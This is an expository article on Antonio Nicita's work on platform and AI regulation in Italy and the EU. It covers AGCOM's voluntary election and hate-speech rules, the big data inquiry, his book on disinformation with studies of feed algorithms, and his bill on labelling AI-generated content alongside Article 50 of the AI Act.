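# Antonio Nicita on platform and AI regulation in Italy and Europe

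## Economist and communications regulator, 2014 to 2020

Antonio Nicita (born in Syracuse, Sicily, in 1968) is an Italian economist and politician who works on the regulation of telecommunications, media and digital platforms. He is professor of economic policy at LUMSA University. From November 2014 to October 2020 he sat on the board of AGCOM, Italy's independent regulator for telecommunications, broadcasting, the press and, increasingly, online platforms. From 2021 to 2022 he was a member of the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments early in the lawmaking process. Since October 2022 he has been a senator for the Partito Democratico, Italy's main centre-left party.

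His academic fields are law and economics (the study of how legal rules change what people and firms do), antitrust and the regulation of network industries. In his *Curriculum vitae*, Nicita (2022) lists a doctorate at Siena on the enforcement of incomplete contracts (agreements that don't cover every eventuality), three years as an economist at the Italian competition authority and a period on the staff of the communications minister Paolo Gentiloni. From 2003 to June 2014 he was also a senior partner in a consultancy that advised companies in regulatory and competition cases. The main clients he lists include Telecom Italia, Vodafone, Fastweb and Sky, which all operate in sectors AGCOM regulates, but no online platforms.

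### What AGCOM could and could not do

Parliament created AGCOM, an independent public regulator, in 1997. Unlike an agency, it does not take orders from the government. A president and four commissioners run it. The government proposes the president, while the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies each elect two commissioners, so the parties pick the commissioners.

AGCOM had real power over broadcasters because it could issue orders, fine companies that ignored them and, just as usefully, monitor programmes. During the 2018 election campaign, its staff monitored television from 29 January to 4 February and concluded that coverage of crimes by immigrants was slanted to feed prejudice. On 6 February, the board sent broadcasters a formal reminder of their duties.

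AGCOM's legal position was much weaker with platforms. Even its right to ask them for figures took years to settle. In 2013, Google's Irish and Italian companies went to court rather than hand over the data that AGCOM collects each year from media and advertising firms. The regional administrative court in Rome did not rule until 14 February 2018, when it decided against Google (TAR Lazio, 2018). In an interview that Blitz Quotidiano reproduced, Nicita welcomed the ruling as both a win and a burden, saying it "takes away our alibis" (translated) for being cautious with the big internet companies.

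AGCOM can also break up dominant positions in the "integrated communications system", the term Italian law uses for media and advertising revenues taken together. This power is meant to protect pluralism, which means citizens' access to a range of independent news sources and political views. AGCOM used it in July 2019 to open a proceeding on online advertising. According to MediaLaws' *Key findings of the Italian joint sector inquiry into Big Data*, this was its first to involve online platforms directly.

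What AGCOM lacked was any power to regulate the content that platforms carried. It had no right to examine how they chose that content, either. The three EU laws that now cover much of this ground did not exist yet:

- The Digital Services Act (DSA), of 2022, is the EU law on how online platforms must handle illegal content, advertising, recommendations and systemic risks. The largest platforms and search engines must assess the risks that their services create, pay for a yearly independent audit and open data to regulators and approved researchers.
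- The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also of 2022, sets duties in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to keep markets open. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above a rival's, and the Commission need not first prove an abuse of dominance.
- The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, puts strict requirements on others, such as AI that screens job applicants, and requires disclosure of some AI-made content.

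### Voluntary rules for elections

AGCOM first responded to online disinformation (false or misleading content spread on purpose) by inviting the platforms to join a working group on pluralism and accuracy of information on digital platforms, which the board set up on 6 November 2017. The legal basis was weak. In *Istituzione di un tavolo tecnico per la garanzia del pluralismo* (2017), the board claimed a role in prompting and coordinating voluntary self-regulation while acknowledging that no statute expressly gave it one. AGCOM (2017) reported that Google, Facebook and Wikipedia attended the first meeting, along with the main press and television groups.

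Nicita sat on the board that approved this project, but it was not his. The rapporteurs, the commissioners who prepare a file and present it to their colleagues, were Antonio Martusciello and Mario Morcellini. They also led the meeting that adopted the group's best-known product.

AGCOM's *Linee guida per la parità di accesso alle piattaforme online* (2018) was a four-page set of guidelines for the general election of 4 March 2018. Italy's law on equal access to the media in campaigns dates from 2000, before social networks, and the guidelines tried to apply its principles to online platforms. Under the guidelines, platforms should offer their campaign tools to all parties on the same terms. Political advertisers should label their advertisements as electoral and identify who commissioned them. Platforms should act promptly on unlawful content, including clips doctored to attribute false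 statements to a candidate, and AGCOM should have a channel for reporting opinion polls published in the last fifteen days before the vote, when the law forbids them. Public bodies should keep their social media accounts out of the campaign. The last two points were softer still. It would be "desirable" for politicians to stop campaigning online on the eve of the vote and on polling day, and Google and Facebook should do more fact-checking.

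None of this was binding, and the guidelines left platforms largely free to choose their own means. MediaLaws noted that the working group did not regard the law on election silence as directly enforceable online. The practical changes were modest. AGCOM's *Disinformazione, Tavolo tecnico approva le linee guida per la parità di accesso* (2018) records that Facebook ran a campaign to help Italian users spot false news, and that Google promoted fact-checking and explained its tools to the parties. AGCOM called the experiment unique in the world. A day later, in a statement from AGCOM (2018), Martusciello himself asked whether regulators had adequate legal tools.

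AGCOM nevertheless kept using this method. For the European election of May 2019, it published a second set of platform commitments (AGCOM, 2019). A year later, it decided to ask for nothing beyond what Facebook, Google and Twitter had already promised across Europe under the EU's 2018 code of practice on disinformation (AGCOM, 2020). By then AGCOM was coordinating the task force of European audiovisual regulators that checked whether the companies complied with the code.

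### Hate speech: binding for television, voluntary online

Nicita's own part is easier to document in the regulation on hate speech, which the board adopted on 15 May 2019. AGCOM's *Approvato il regolamento per il contrasto alle espressioni d'odio (hatespeech)* (2019) states that he was the regulation's rapporteur, which means he led the work on it, though the board made the decision.

AGCOM's *Regolamento recante disposizioni in materia di rispetto della dignità umana* (2019) defined hate speech as content liable to spread hatred and discrimination, and to incite violence, against a target group by means of stereotypes. After an isolated breach by a broadcaster, AGCOM would hear the company, then write to it and publish the fact. A systematic or very serious breach led to formal proceedings and a warning not to repeat the conduct, and a broadcaster that ignored the warning faced a fine.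 Under a separate chapter, AGCOM would promote codes of conduct with video-sharing platforms, which were to report every three months on how they looked for hateful content, but the regulation set no penalty for platforms that failed to report.

In the consultation, most participants, broadcasters among them, pointed out that hate speech spreads mainly on the web, while the binding duties fell on television and radio. AGCOM did not really dispute this. It replied that existing statutes did not let it regulate content on video-sharing platforms, so it could go no further than co-regulation.

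The second objection was about free expression. Broadcasters warned that nearly any content could be said to feed prejudice, and that the regulator would end up second-guessing editors. AGCOM conceded a good deal. It deleted a detailed article on how to report on groups at risk of discrimination and its list of monitoring criteria, dropped a planned committee of experts, and accepted complaints only from representative organisations. It presented the cuts as a guarantee of editorial freedom. But AGCOM had included the criteria to make its supervision more transparent, and after the cuts newsrooms had less guidance on what would count as a breach. ARTICLE 19 (2019), the free-expression organisation, still had several concerns about the final text and urged AGCOM to bring the rules into line with international standards.

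The gap on platforms closed only after Nicita had left. A new media code introduced specific provisions on hate speech for video-sharing services, as AGCOM (2022) noted when it began revising the regulation. The board approved the revised regulation in February 2023.

### The big data inquiry

The most substantial work from these years was a slower, non-binding inquiry into big data, the very large stores of personal and other data that online firms collect and analyse. AGCOM, the competition authority (AGCM) and the data protection authority (the Garante) opened it jointly on 30 May 2017. They held about forty hearings and sent information requests to the large digital companies. In an interim report in June 2018, AGCOM found that with many apps, the lower the price, the more permissions the app requested on the user's phone. This was sometimes true even between the free and paid versions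 of the same app.

Nicita was rapporteur for AGCOM's decision of 27 November 2019 to close the inquiry. In AGCOM's *Chiusura indagine conoscitiva sui Big Data* (2019), the board found that the quantity and quality of a firm's data, and the algorithms it runs on them, strongly affect its market position. It also found that a few international companies had gained this power, which let them influence opinion as well as prices. Users' right to move their data to a competitor was proving weak in practice because technology and social ties kept them where they were.

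By then, a decree of September 2019 had confined the board to ordinary business and urgent acts until Parliament chose successors, who took their seats only in October 2020. The three authorities published the full report on 10 February 2020, and the programme of a conference nine days later listed Nicita as presenting AGCOM's proposals.

The recommendations had come out earlier, in July 2019, and they contain the idea that matters most for Nicita's later work. AGCM, AGCOM and the Garante privacy wrote that competition is useful for pluralism but insufficient. A reader with access to a thousand sources may still see only those that confirm what he already thinks, partly because he chooses them and partly because an algorithm has learned his choices. Older pluralism rules dealt with supply, meaning who owns the channels and who gets airtime, but this problem was one of demand. Nicita returned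 to that theme in his 2021 book on disinformation.

### The call for audit and inspection

Nicita had publicly argued for new powers two months before those recommendations. On 9 May 2019, at the Turin book fair, he presented *Big Data*, his book with Marco Delmastro, an economist at AGCOM. He argued that people's data have commercial value because firms use them both to target advertising at each person and to improve the targeting algorithms. He said they also have political value, because campaigners can use the same profiles to send each voter messages that reinforce or polarise the views the profile reveals.

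Nicita admitted that nobody yet had all the answers on how to reconcile the trade in information with privacy, security, competition and pluralism. In the meantime, independent competition and pluralism authorities should have "at least" powers of "audit and inspection" over the economic use of data (translated), according to AGCOM's *Pluralismo e Big Data, Nicita, “L’autoregolazione non basta”* (the quoted words mean "self-regulation is not enough"). They should have these powers soon, because the platforms' expansion and disinformation campaigns moved faster than the law.

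In that speech, Nicita wanted the regulator to have "at least" the power to inspect platforms. He did not ask for power to remove posts or change a ranking. There is a good economic reason to start with inspection.

To judge whether a firm is dominant, economists often ask whether customers would leave if it raised its price by five per cent. This test does not work for most platforms, because they charge their users nothing. An investigator instead has to use information on the firm's own servers to find out how much it earns from each user's attention, what data it holds that a rival could not collect, and how much its predictions improve as the data grow.

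Pluralism is even harder to assess. AGCOM could judge a week of television because everyone who tuned in saw the same broadcast and staff could play it back. Social media feeds differ for every user, so there is no equivalent recording to review. An official who opens an account sees only that account's feed. Researchers can see more by using test profiles or volunteers who share their data, but they cannot tell how closely their sample resembles the whole. This is one reason scholars still disagree about how strong "echo chambers" are.

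The same problem undermines voluntary promises. If a platform reports that it has removed most hateful videos, a regulator needs to know how many there were, who counted them and what the system recommended in the meantime. The quarterly reports in AGCOM's own hate-speech regulation would have had this problem. In July the three authorities said that AGCOM's experience had shown the limits of self-regulation without audit and inspection, and that there was no verifiable reporting on how platforms applied their own rules on false information and hate speech. They asked Parliament to give pluralism authorities access to the profiling that selects content and to the results of those rules. They also wanted AGCM and AGCOM to have stronger powers to demand information outside formal proceedings, with fines for companies that refused, stalled or misled them.

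That request partly overlaps with Nicita's. He spoke of the economic use of data in general and also had competition authorities in mind, while the joint text ties audit and inspection to pluralism and the selection of content. The text also comes from three institutions and does not credit him with the idea.

There are several objections to such powers. Google's five-year lawsuit over a much milder request suggests that large companies would resist inspections. Inspections can also expose trade secrets and compromise users' privacy, since records of what a platform recommended also show what people read. The three authorities accepted some of these objections. They wrote that any duty to open up data must be necessary and proportionate, and that access to personal data must be weighed against the right to data protection. There is also a political concern, because parties elect AGCOM's commissioners,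 who would be inspecting the systems that determine which political news citizens see. Independence from ministers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and the power to inspect can become a source of informal pressure even if no one issues an order.

Other critics thought AGCOM had done too little. When the new board took over in October 2020, Vincenzo Vita, a junior communications minister when Parliament passed the 1997 law, wrote in Blitz Quotidiano that the authority had failed the digital challenge. He said it should have refereed the transition to an age of algorithms, and he wanted a break with the past. His criticism of the results is fair, since after three years of working groups no platform in Italy had a binding duty to show AGCOM how it selected the news. But it is less fair to blame the board alone, because it had asked for the power to examine this, which only Parliament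 or the EU could grant.

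## Disinformation as a market, and his case for platform rules

Nicita left AGCOM a month before the 2020 US presidential election, in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. His next book, *The Market for Truths* (*Il mercato delle verità*, 2021), discusses both events throughout, with examples ranging from the "birther" rumour that Barack Obama was not born in the United States to false science about the virus. Continuing from the big data inquiry, it mainly asks why many people end up further from the facts when they can choose among more sources than ever.

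### From a market of ideas to a market for truths

Defenders of free speech often liken public debate to a market. The legal philosopher Francesco Biondo sets out the reasoning in *Mercato delle idee e fake news* (2023). On this view, people bring claims to the market as traders bring goods, and they spend time, money and reputation on them. Others test the claims and reject the false ones, and each new idea forces people who defend rival ideas to improve their arguments. Nobody needs a censor to decide in advance which claims are true, and a censor might well suppress one that later proved right. Biondo traces the idea from John Milton through John Stuart Mill to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. In 1997 the US Supreme Court applied it to the internet and presumed that government regulation of content does more to hinder the exchange of ideas than to help it.

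When Nicita lectured on his book in Lugano in November 2022, he attacked the assumption that people who consume information are rational and make up their own minds, according to Università della Svizzera italiana's *Social media and misinformation* (2022). Cognitive research has shown that their rationality is limited, and the market for disinformation depends on this. A chapter of the book covers the reasons, including stereotypes, partisanship and, in the words of one heading, "lying to oneself" (translated).

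The bias itself is old, but in Nicita's account platforms now amplify it by profiling each user and selecting content to match the user's preferences. Suppliers of news or propaganda then compete by offering each audience the plausible facts it already wants to believe. Nicita calls this system the market for truths, in the plural because every audience can have its own. Polarisation grows as the audiences drift apart, and the resulting bubbles make the people inside them easier to manipulate.

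Suppliers of information already compete hard to be believed, so this market already has the competition that an economist would normally prescribe for one that works badly. Nicita argued in Lugano that the main problem is no longer access to information but its selection.

Biondo accepts much of this but wants to keep the old metaphor. He treats false news as pollution, a harm that its producers impose on everyone else, and discusses both the economist Paul Romer's proposal to tax the platforms and the EU's rules. Nicita's book also has a section on the failures of the market of ideas, so the two works are closer than their titles suggest. But the choice of metaphor affects the remedy. Nicita sees the problem as the way a feed matches claims to people, and a tax can make pollution more expensive without changing that matching.

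### When the accurate report loses

A small example makes the mechanism easier to see. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it is not Nicita's own.

Suppose readers value both accuracy and agreement with their beliefs. Score each news item from 0 to 1 on both, and let *w* be the weight that readers put on accuracy. The chance that a reader clicks is

10% × [*w* × accuracy + (1 − *w*) × agreement].

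An accurate report scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for agreement, because it tells nobody quite what they hoped to hear. A slanted item scores only 0.3 for accuracy. It scores 0.9 for agreement with readers on its own side and 0.1 with readers on the other. If *w* is 0.4, and half of the public leans each way, the expected clicks per 1,000 readers are:

| Item | Left-leaning readers | Right-leaning readers | Mixed public |
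|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Item slanted left | 66 | 18 | 42 |
| Item slanted right | 18 | 66 | 42 |

A newspaper with one front page for everybody would lead with the accurate report, since 60 is more than 42. With the same readers and articles, a feed that ranks separately for each reader puts the left-slanted item on top for one half of the public and the right-slanted item for the other. The slanted items get only six more clicks in a thousand, but that is enough to rank them first every time.

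The accurate report scores 0.6 higher on accuracy and 0.5 lower on agreement. It therefore loses when 0.6*w* is less than 0.5(1 − *w*), that is, when *w* is below about 0.45. Readers who weighed the two qualities equally would still see the accurate report first.

Plausibility matters so much in Nicita's account because readers can't observe accuracy and can only judge whether something looks accurate. If a skilled writer makes the slanted item look like a 0.6, the threshold rises to about 0.63, and the readers who weigh both equally get the slanted item too.

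The example covers only what people see. The further claim that regularly seeing slanted items makes them more polarised needs its own evidence.

### What experiments on feeds have found

The largest tests date from the 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics run experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues studied 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order while the others kept the normal ranked feed.

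The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences, as Nicita's argument would predict. But on both platforms they saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, polarisation on issues and dislike of the other party's supporters (affective polarisation) did not change significantly.

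In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) tested the bubble's effects directly by reducing what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The reduction had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes the researchers had listed in advance, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

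These results are awkward for the book but don't refute it. Three months is short for people who had used Facebook for years. Meta was also running emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed was probably cleaner than usual, a criticism Bagchi and colleagues made in a 2024 letter to *Science*. More fundamentally, Nicita's claim is largely about suppliers. He argues that publishers and politicians learn what the feed rewards and produce more of it. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't change those incentives, so it cannot detect that effect.

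More recent work has found effects by changing the feed in other ways. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran their experiment without the platform's cooperation. They gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension during the 2024 US campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, warming when the posts were moved down and cooling when they were moved up. The researchers compare this shift to about three years of change in the American population. Nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts.

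Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation.

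This last experiment supports Nicita's worry about selection better than it supports his account of the market. X's feed promoted conservative content and moved opinion in one direction, which looks more like an editor's power than a market response to demand. A feed that simply gave each audience what it wanted should push left and right apart.

There is also some doubt about the word "demand", because clicks are a poor measure of what people want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about posts from their own ranked and chronological feeds. The ranking amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side, yet users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them. The market for truths may therefore serve its customers even worse than Nicita's argument implies.

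### Rules without a judge of truth

Nicita wants media law to protect a right not to be misinformed, alongside the right to be informed. In Lugano he proposed to do this through transparency about how information flows, control of profiling, and more power for users. His slides for the Italian think tank Astrid, *Pluralismo e democrazia nella società digitale*, add powers of audit and inspection, which he had sought at AGCOM. They also point towards co-regulation, in which the law sets duties and leaves companies some choice in how they meet them.

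The obvious objection is that somebody will have to decide what is true. In *Inchiostri*, a short book notice in the magazine *Formiche*, Scaringella (2021) describes the book's aim as rules that reconcile free expression with democracy while "always favouring the truth" (translated). A free-speech advocate would find that alarming, because governments have their own interests in what counts as disinformation and the market of ideas was attractive because it needed no official judge.

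The first view of moderation in Nicita's slides is the objection that "it's censorship!" (translated). He replies partly with history. He questions the famous line about defending to the death a person's right to speak, which Voltaire never wrote, and contrasts it with a passage from Voltaire's *Treatise on Tolerance* that lets citizens think as they please provided they do not disturb public order. Mill also limited his defence of liberty where speech causes harm.

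The stronger part of the reply is that platforms already remove and rank speech under their own terms of service, so refusing to regulate leaves those decisions with private companies. Nicita's main remedies also deal with how platforms select content. A reader can learn why an item appeared, or stop a company from using past clicks to choose the next one, without any official ruling on whether the item is accurate.

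He also borrows an argument from the economist Ronald Coase, whose "paradox" has its own section in the book's last chapter. In 1974 Coase pointed out that many people who want the state to protect buyers of ordinary goods reject such protection for buyers of ideas, although buyers of ideas are hardly better placed to judge quality. The Objective's *Law and censorship in social media* (2022) takes Coase to mean that the market for ideas fails more often than others, but it is just as sceptical of the EU's new rules, because a failing market does not prove that a regulator would do better.

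Nicita's answer works well for transparency and control of profiling. In the example above, a click-ranked feed that could not distinguish left from right would put the accurate report first without any official judging it. The right not to be misinformed is harder to defend. If people could enforce it in court, a judge would have to decide whether they had been misinformed, so an official would again be judging accuracy.

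The experiments make this tension worse. A chronological feed is about as neutral as a feed can be, but on Facebook and Instagram it increased untrustworthy content and did not reduce polarisation. The reranking that did reduce hostility on X depended on researchers defining antidemocratic posts and a language model finding them. It is reasonable for a user to choose such a filter, but much less comfortable for a state to require it. Nicita seems aware of the risk, since he warns in his slides that going beyond the platforms' own terms of service could have counterproductive effects. He also notes there, in capital letters, that disinformation spreads through mainstream media too.

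### Platform power, the DMA and the DSA

In his academic work on competition, Nicita asks how so few companies came to control the selection. *Big data and big techs* (2020), which he wrote with Marciano and Ramello, describes "platform capitalism" as a dilemma between decentralisation and concentration. Almost anyone can publish or sell online, but most of that activity passes through a few firms.

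A social network's growth reinforces itself because the network is worth more to each user when more people are on it, which economists call a network effect. More users also give the platform more attention to sell to advertisers and more data on what holds that attention. The platform uses the data to match users with posts and advertisements more closely, so advertisers pay more and users have less reason to leave. A competitor can copy the software but starts without the users or their data. Nicita's curriculum vitae lists a 2021 paper with Glass and Gori that makes a case for "dynamic first viewer advantages" in platform dominance.

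Advertising connects this loop to disinformation, because a company that earns money from attention has no financial reason to prefer the report with 60 clicks to the item with 66. A new competitor with the same business model would have none either, which fits the three authorities' view in 2019 that competition is not enough for pluralism. If Nicita is right about demand, Europe needs the DSA as well as the DMA.

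Nicita treats both subjects most fully in *Regulating Digital Markets*, which he wrote with Antonio Manganelli, another law-and-economics scholar. The book has one chapter on the market power of big technology companies, another on their role in online information, and a final chapter on private power "between antitrust and regulation". It came out in March 2022, before the EU had adopted either law. European digital policy was "not yet complete and effective", according to the book's description.

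Nicita's statements on the DMA since then are hard to find, as are his views on how the Commission has enforced either law.

The Commission has at least begun to use the DSA on matters Nicita cares about. On 5 December 2025 it imposed its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data (Vicinanza, 2026, *Il primo atto di enforcement del Digital Services Act tra tensioni geopolitiche*). In November 2026 it provisionally found that the design of the algorithms behind TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the law (Cuomo, 2026, *UE*, Eunews).

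## Labels, deepfakes and copyright: his proposals on generative AI from 2023

Generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request, reached the general public in late 2022, a few weeks after Nicita entered the Senate. In his market for truths, it lowered the cost of supplying claims. A campaign that once needed a writer for each audience could now get twenty plausible versions of a claim in a minute. Nicita responded with a bill on labelling AI-generated content.

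He presented bill 917 on 19 October 2023 with 20 other senators from his party. The introductory report, published with the bill in Senato della Repubblica's *Misure sulla trasparenza dei contenuti generati da intelligenza artificiale* (2023), lists his concerns, including disinformation, the checking of sources, copyright, people's rights over their own image and liability for defamation. The report treats labels as too urgent to wait for the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating.

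The bill has three articles. Article 1 defines AI-generated content as all editorial content, including text, video, images and voices, that AI systems create "in whole or in part" (translated). It does not define "editorial".

Article 2 requires this content to carry both a label and a watermark, an embedded mark that lets people or software trace the content's origin. Anyone who publishes or spreads the content, in any medium, must also put a visible, easily understood notice at the beginning and end. According to the report, the notice could read "AI Made". AGCOM would have 60 days after the law takes effect to write the detailed rules.

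Under Article 3, AGCOM would monitor compliance. Its rules would also cover how to report unlabelled content, how to remove it and what penalties apply. The bill requires only that penalties match the seriousness of the breach, and sets no minimum or maximum fine.

That is a lot to settle in 60 days. The proposal would also give AGCOM power over content, which goes further than the inspection he called for in 2019. But the only ground for removal would be a missing label, so AGCOM would not have to decide whether the content was true.

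### How far "in part" reaches

The duty to label a hypothetical newspaper article about the closure of a local hospital depends on how much of the work AI does and on what the editor does afterwards.

| How the newspaper makes the article | Visible label under bill 917 | Visible label under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter writes it, AI corrects the spelling, editor checks the substance | Unclear | No |
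| Reporter writes it, AI rewrites one paragraph, editor checks the substance | Yes | No |
| AI writes it, editor checks the substance and takes responsibility | Yes | No |
| AI writes it, newspaper publishes it after a spell-check | Yes | Yes |

The first row is unclear because correcting a comma hardly "creates" an article, but the bill's definition expressly covers machine learning and neural networks, which many spell-checkers use. The bill applies much more clearly once AI has rewritten a paragraph, and the article then needs a watermark and two notices, just like an article that no human has read. AGCOM could not easily have corrected this in its rules, because the bill let it decide how to label content but not which content needed a label.

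Readers are likely to draw the wrong conclusion from such a label. Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain for *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024). The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The researchers traced the effect to an assumption that AI had done all the work without supervision. The careful reporter in the second row would therefore lose trust, while a rival who invented a story without AI would need no label.

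### The bill and Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 avoids much of this by dividing the duties between providers and deployers. The text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers, the people and organisations that use these systems professionally, must tell the public when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, and when text they publish to inform people on matters of public interest was generated or altered by AI.

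Nicita's bill put both duties on the publisher. This would have been awkward for text, because the usual watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording that the model produces as it generates the text, and a newspaper cannot easily add it later.

The exceptions differ even more. Under the AI Act, text needs no visible label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. Spell-checking does not count as review, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that a newspaper loses the exception if AI makes a material change after the editor's approval. Providers need not mark the results of standard editing, which includes grammar correction according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. Deepfakes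 in obviously satirical or artistic works still need a disclosure, but it must not spoil the work.

Bill 917 had none of these exceptions. The AI Act also does not apply at all to people who make deepfakes in a private capacity and post them on social media, a gap that may be more serious for disinformation. The bill might have covered them, depending on how AGCOM and the courts interpreted "editorial".

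Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's digital omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, changed only one part of it, the paragraph on codes of practice. The omnibus became Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. A ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect the same day, Jarovsky reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Companies that break the marking and labelling rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

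Italy now has labelling rules, but they came from the EU and are narrower than those Nicita proposed. Article 50 allows national law to impose other transparency duties on deployers, and a more careful version of his bill might still be compatible with it.

### From bill to amendments

As of late April 2024, the Senate's file on bill 917 showed no debate. The government introduced its own AI bill the following month, and Nicita and his colleagues then tried to add labelling rules to it.

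In the Senate debate of 19 March 2025, Nicita argued that a law without transparency about AI content leaves consumers on their own (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025). He said consumers should be able to tell whether AI produced something, because this affects freedom of information and pluralism.

That July, after the Chamber of Deputies had changed the government's bill, Nicita co-signed several amendments whose first signatory was his party colleague Lorenzo Basso. The Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) contains three of these amendments on labels. One repeated Article 2 of bill 917 almost word for word, and another extended the label from editorial content to all AI content.

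The third was much better targeted. It required a visible "IA" mark (the Italian abbreviation for AI) only on informative content that AI had made or altered to present untrue facts as true, and it exempted obvious satire and art. This would have spared the hospital reporter, but somebody would have had to decide whether the facts were true, which the cruder label does not require.

All three were ruled inadmissible, probably because the Senate could discuss only the Chamber's changes at that stage. We can therefore infer little from the outcome about what the majority thought of labels.

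On 17 September 2025, the day Italy's AI law received final approval, Nicita complained that his side's deepfake amendments had gone unanswered, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025) for that sitting. His complaint was justified on labels, but the government did act on deepfakes through criminal law. The AI law made it an offence to harm people by spreading deceptive AI-made images, videos or recordings of them without their consent.

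Deputies from his party have proposed related bills in the Chamber of Deputies. Anna Ascani's bill on deceptive AI content in election campaigns combines labels with blocking powers for AGCOM, according to a Chamber committee opinion. Another bill, *Disposizioni per la tutela dell'identità personale contro la diffusione di immagini*, deals with AI-made images and personal identity.

### The complaint about the League's images

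In his September speech Nicita also said he had complained to AGCOM about a governing party's use of AI for discriminatory propaganda and hate speech. He did not name the party, but the description fits a complaint of 17 April 2025 against the League, led by deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini. Nicita's party submitted it with the Greens and Left Alliance. In Arab News' *Italy’s far-right League faces complaint over ‘racist, Islamophobic’ AI-generated images*, Nicita accuses the League of using AI to portray immigrants and Arabs as "potential criminals, thieves and rapists".

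Nazari and De Sessa (2024), in *Salvini and Lega’s electoral campaign uses non-watermarked AI images*, counted 19 posts by Salvini and the League with apparently AI-generated, unwatermarked images in the weeks before the 2024 European election. The League answered the 2025 complaint by saying that all its images were based on facts, according to EDMO's *How the European far right is using AI-generated content to engage voters*.

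AGCOM does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint, and Nicita reported no result when he raised it in the Senate five months later. This is disappointing, because AGCOM was better equipped than when he was there, as it now coordinates DSA enforcement in Italy.

Bill 917 would not have helped much here, because a picture of an immigrant attacking a woman conveys the same message with "AI Made" in the corner. A party that says its pictures illustrate real events can accept the label and keep publishing them. Nicita objected to the hatred in the pictures, which is a matter for hate-speech rules.

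Under Article 50, a party would now have to label such a picture if it looked authentic. The European Commission's test for a deepfake covers people and events that could plausibly exist, so a picture of an invented attacker counts. But nobody has to retroactively label content from before 2 August 2026.

### What labels do to belief

Nicita told the Senate in September that people wrongly think of generative AI as a machine that simply talks. He described it as a relationship that always has a human side, which is why it raises questions of knowledge, freedom and even truth. This fits his book, where people's wish to believe a claim is a large part of the explanation. It also suggests that telling people about the machine will have limited effects.

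Recent experiments support the same conclusion. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), by Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

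Video may be even harder to discount. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants fake video confessions. Many still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even when they had been warned that it was fake and believed the warning.

A label lowers trust in a headline but does not weaken an argument. A plausible reason is that readers have to take a headline on trust but can judge an argument for themselves, whoever wrote it. Claims in Nicita's market for truths can work either like headlines or like arguments, so labels should help against only some of them. Labels are still worth having, since people may reasonably want to know what they are looking at, but they are a weak defence against manipulation. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic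 Resilience?*, reaches a similar view of the EU's rules, which he thinks can improve accountability but cannot deal with the wider threats to democracy alone.

### Letting models learn and paying the sources

On copyright, Nicita wants AI models to be able to learn from protected works, and he wants the people behind those works to be paid. He set out both aims on 17 September in support of a non-binding motion by Basso, which the Senate rejected.

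One of the July amendments he co-signed would allow AI developers to train on protected works without the owner's consent, for research, technological development and innovation, provided the copies did not compete directly with the originals. If a developer then sold a new product to which those works had contributed, it would have to add a watermark showing which works it had used and how much they contributed to the product's value. Once a year it would have to notify the owners and make them a fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory offer. AGCOM would set the method for calculating prices and the minimum contribution that qualified for payment, and would settle disputes.

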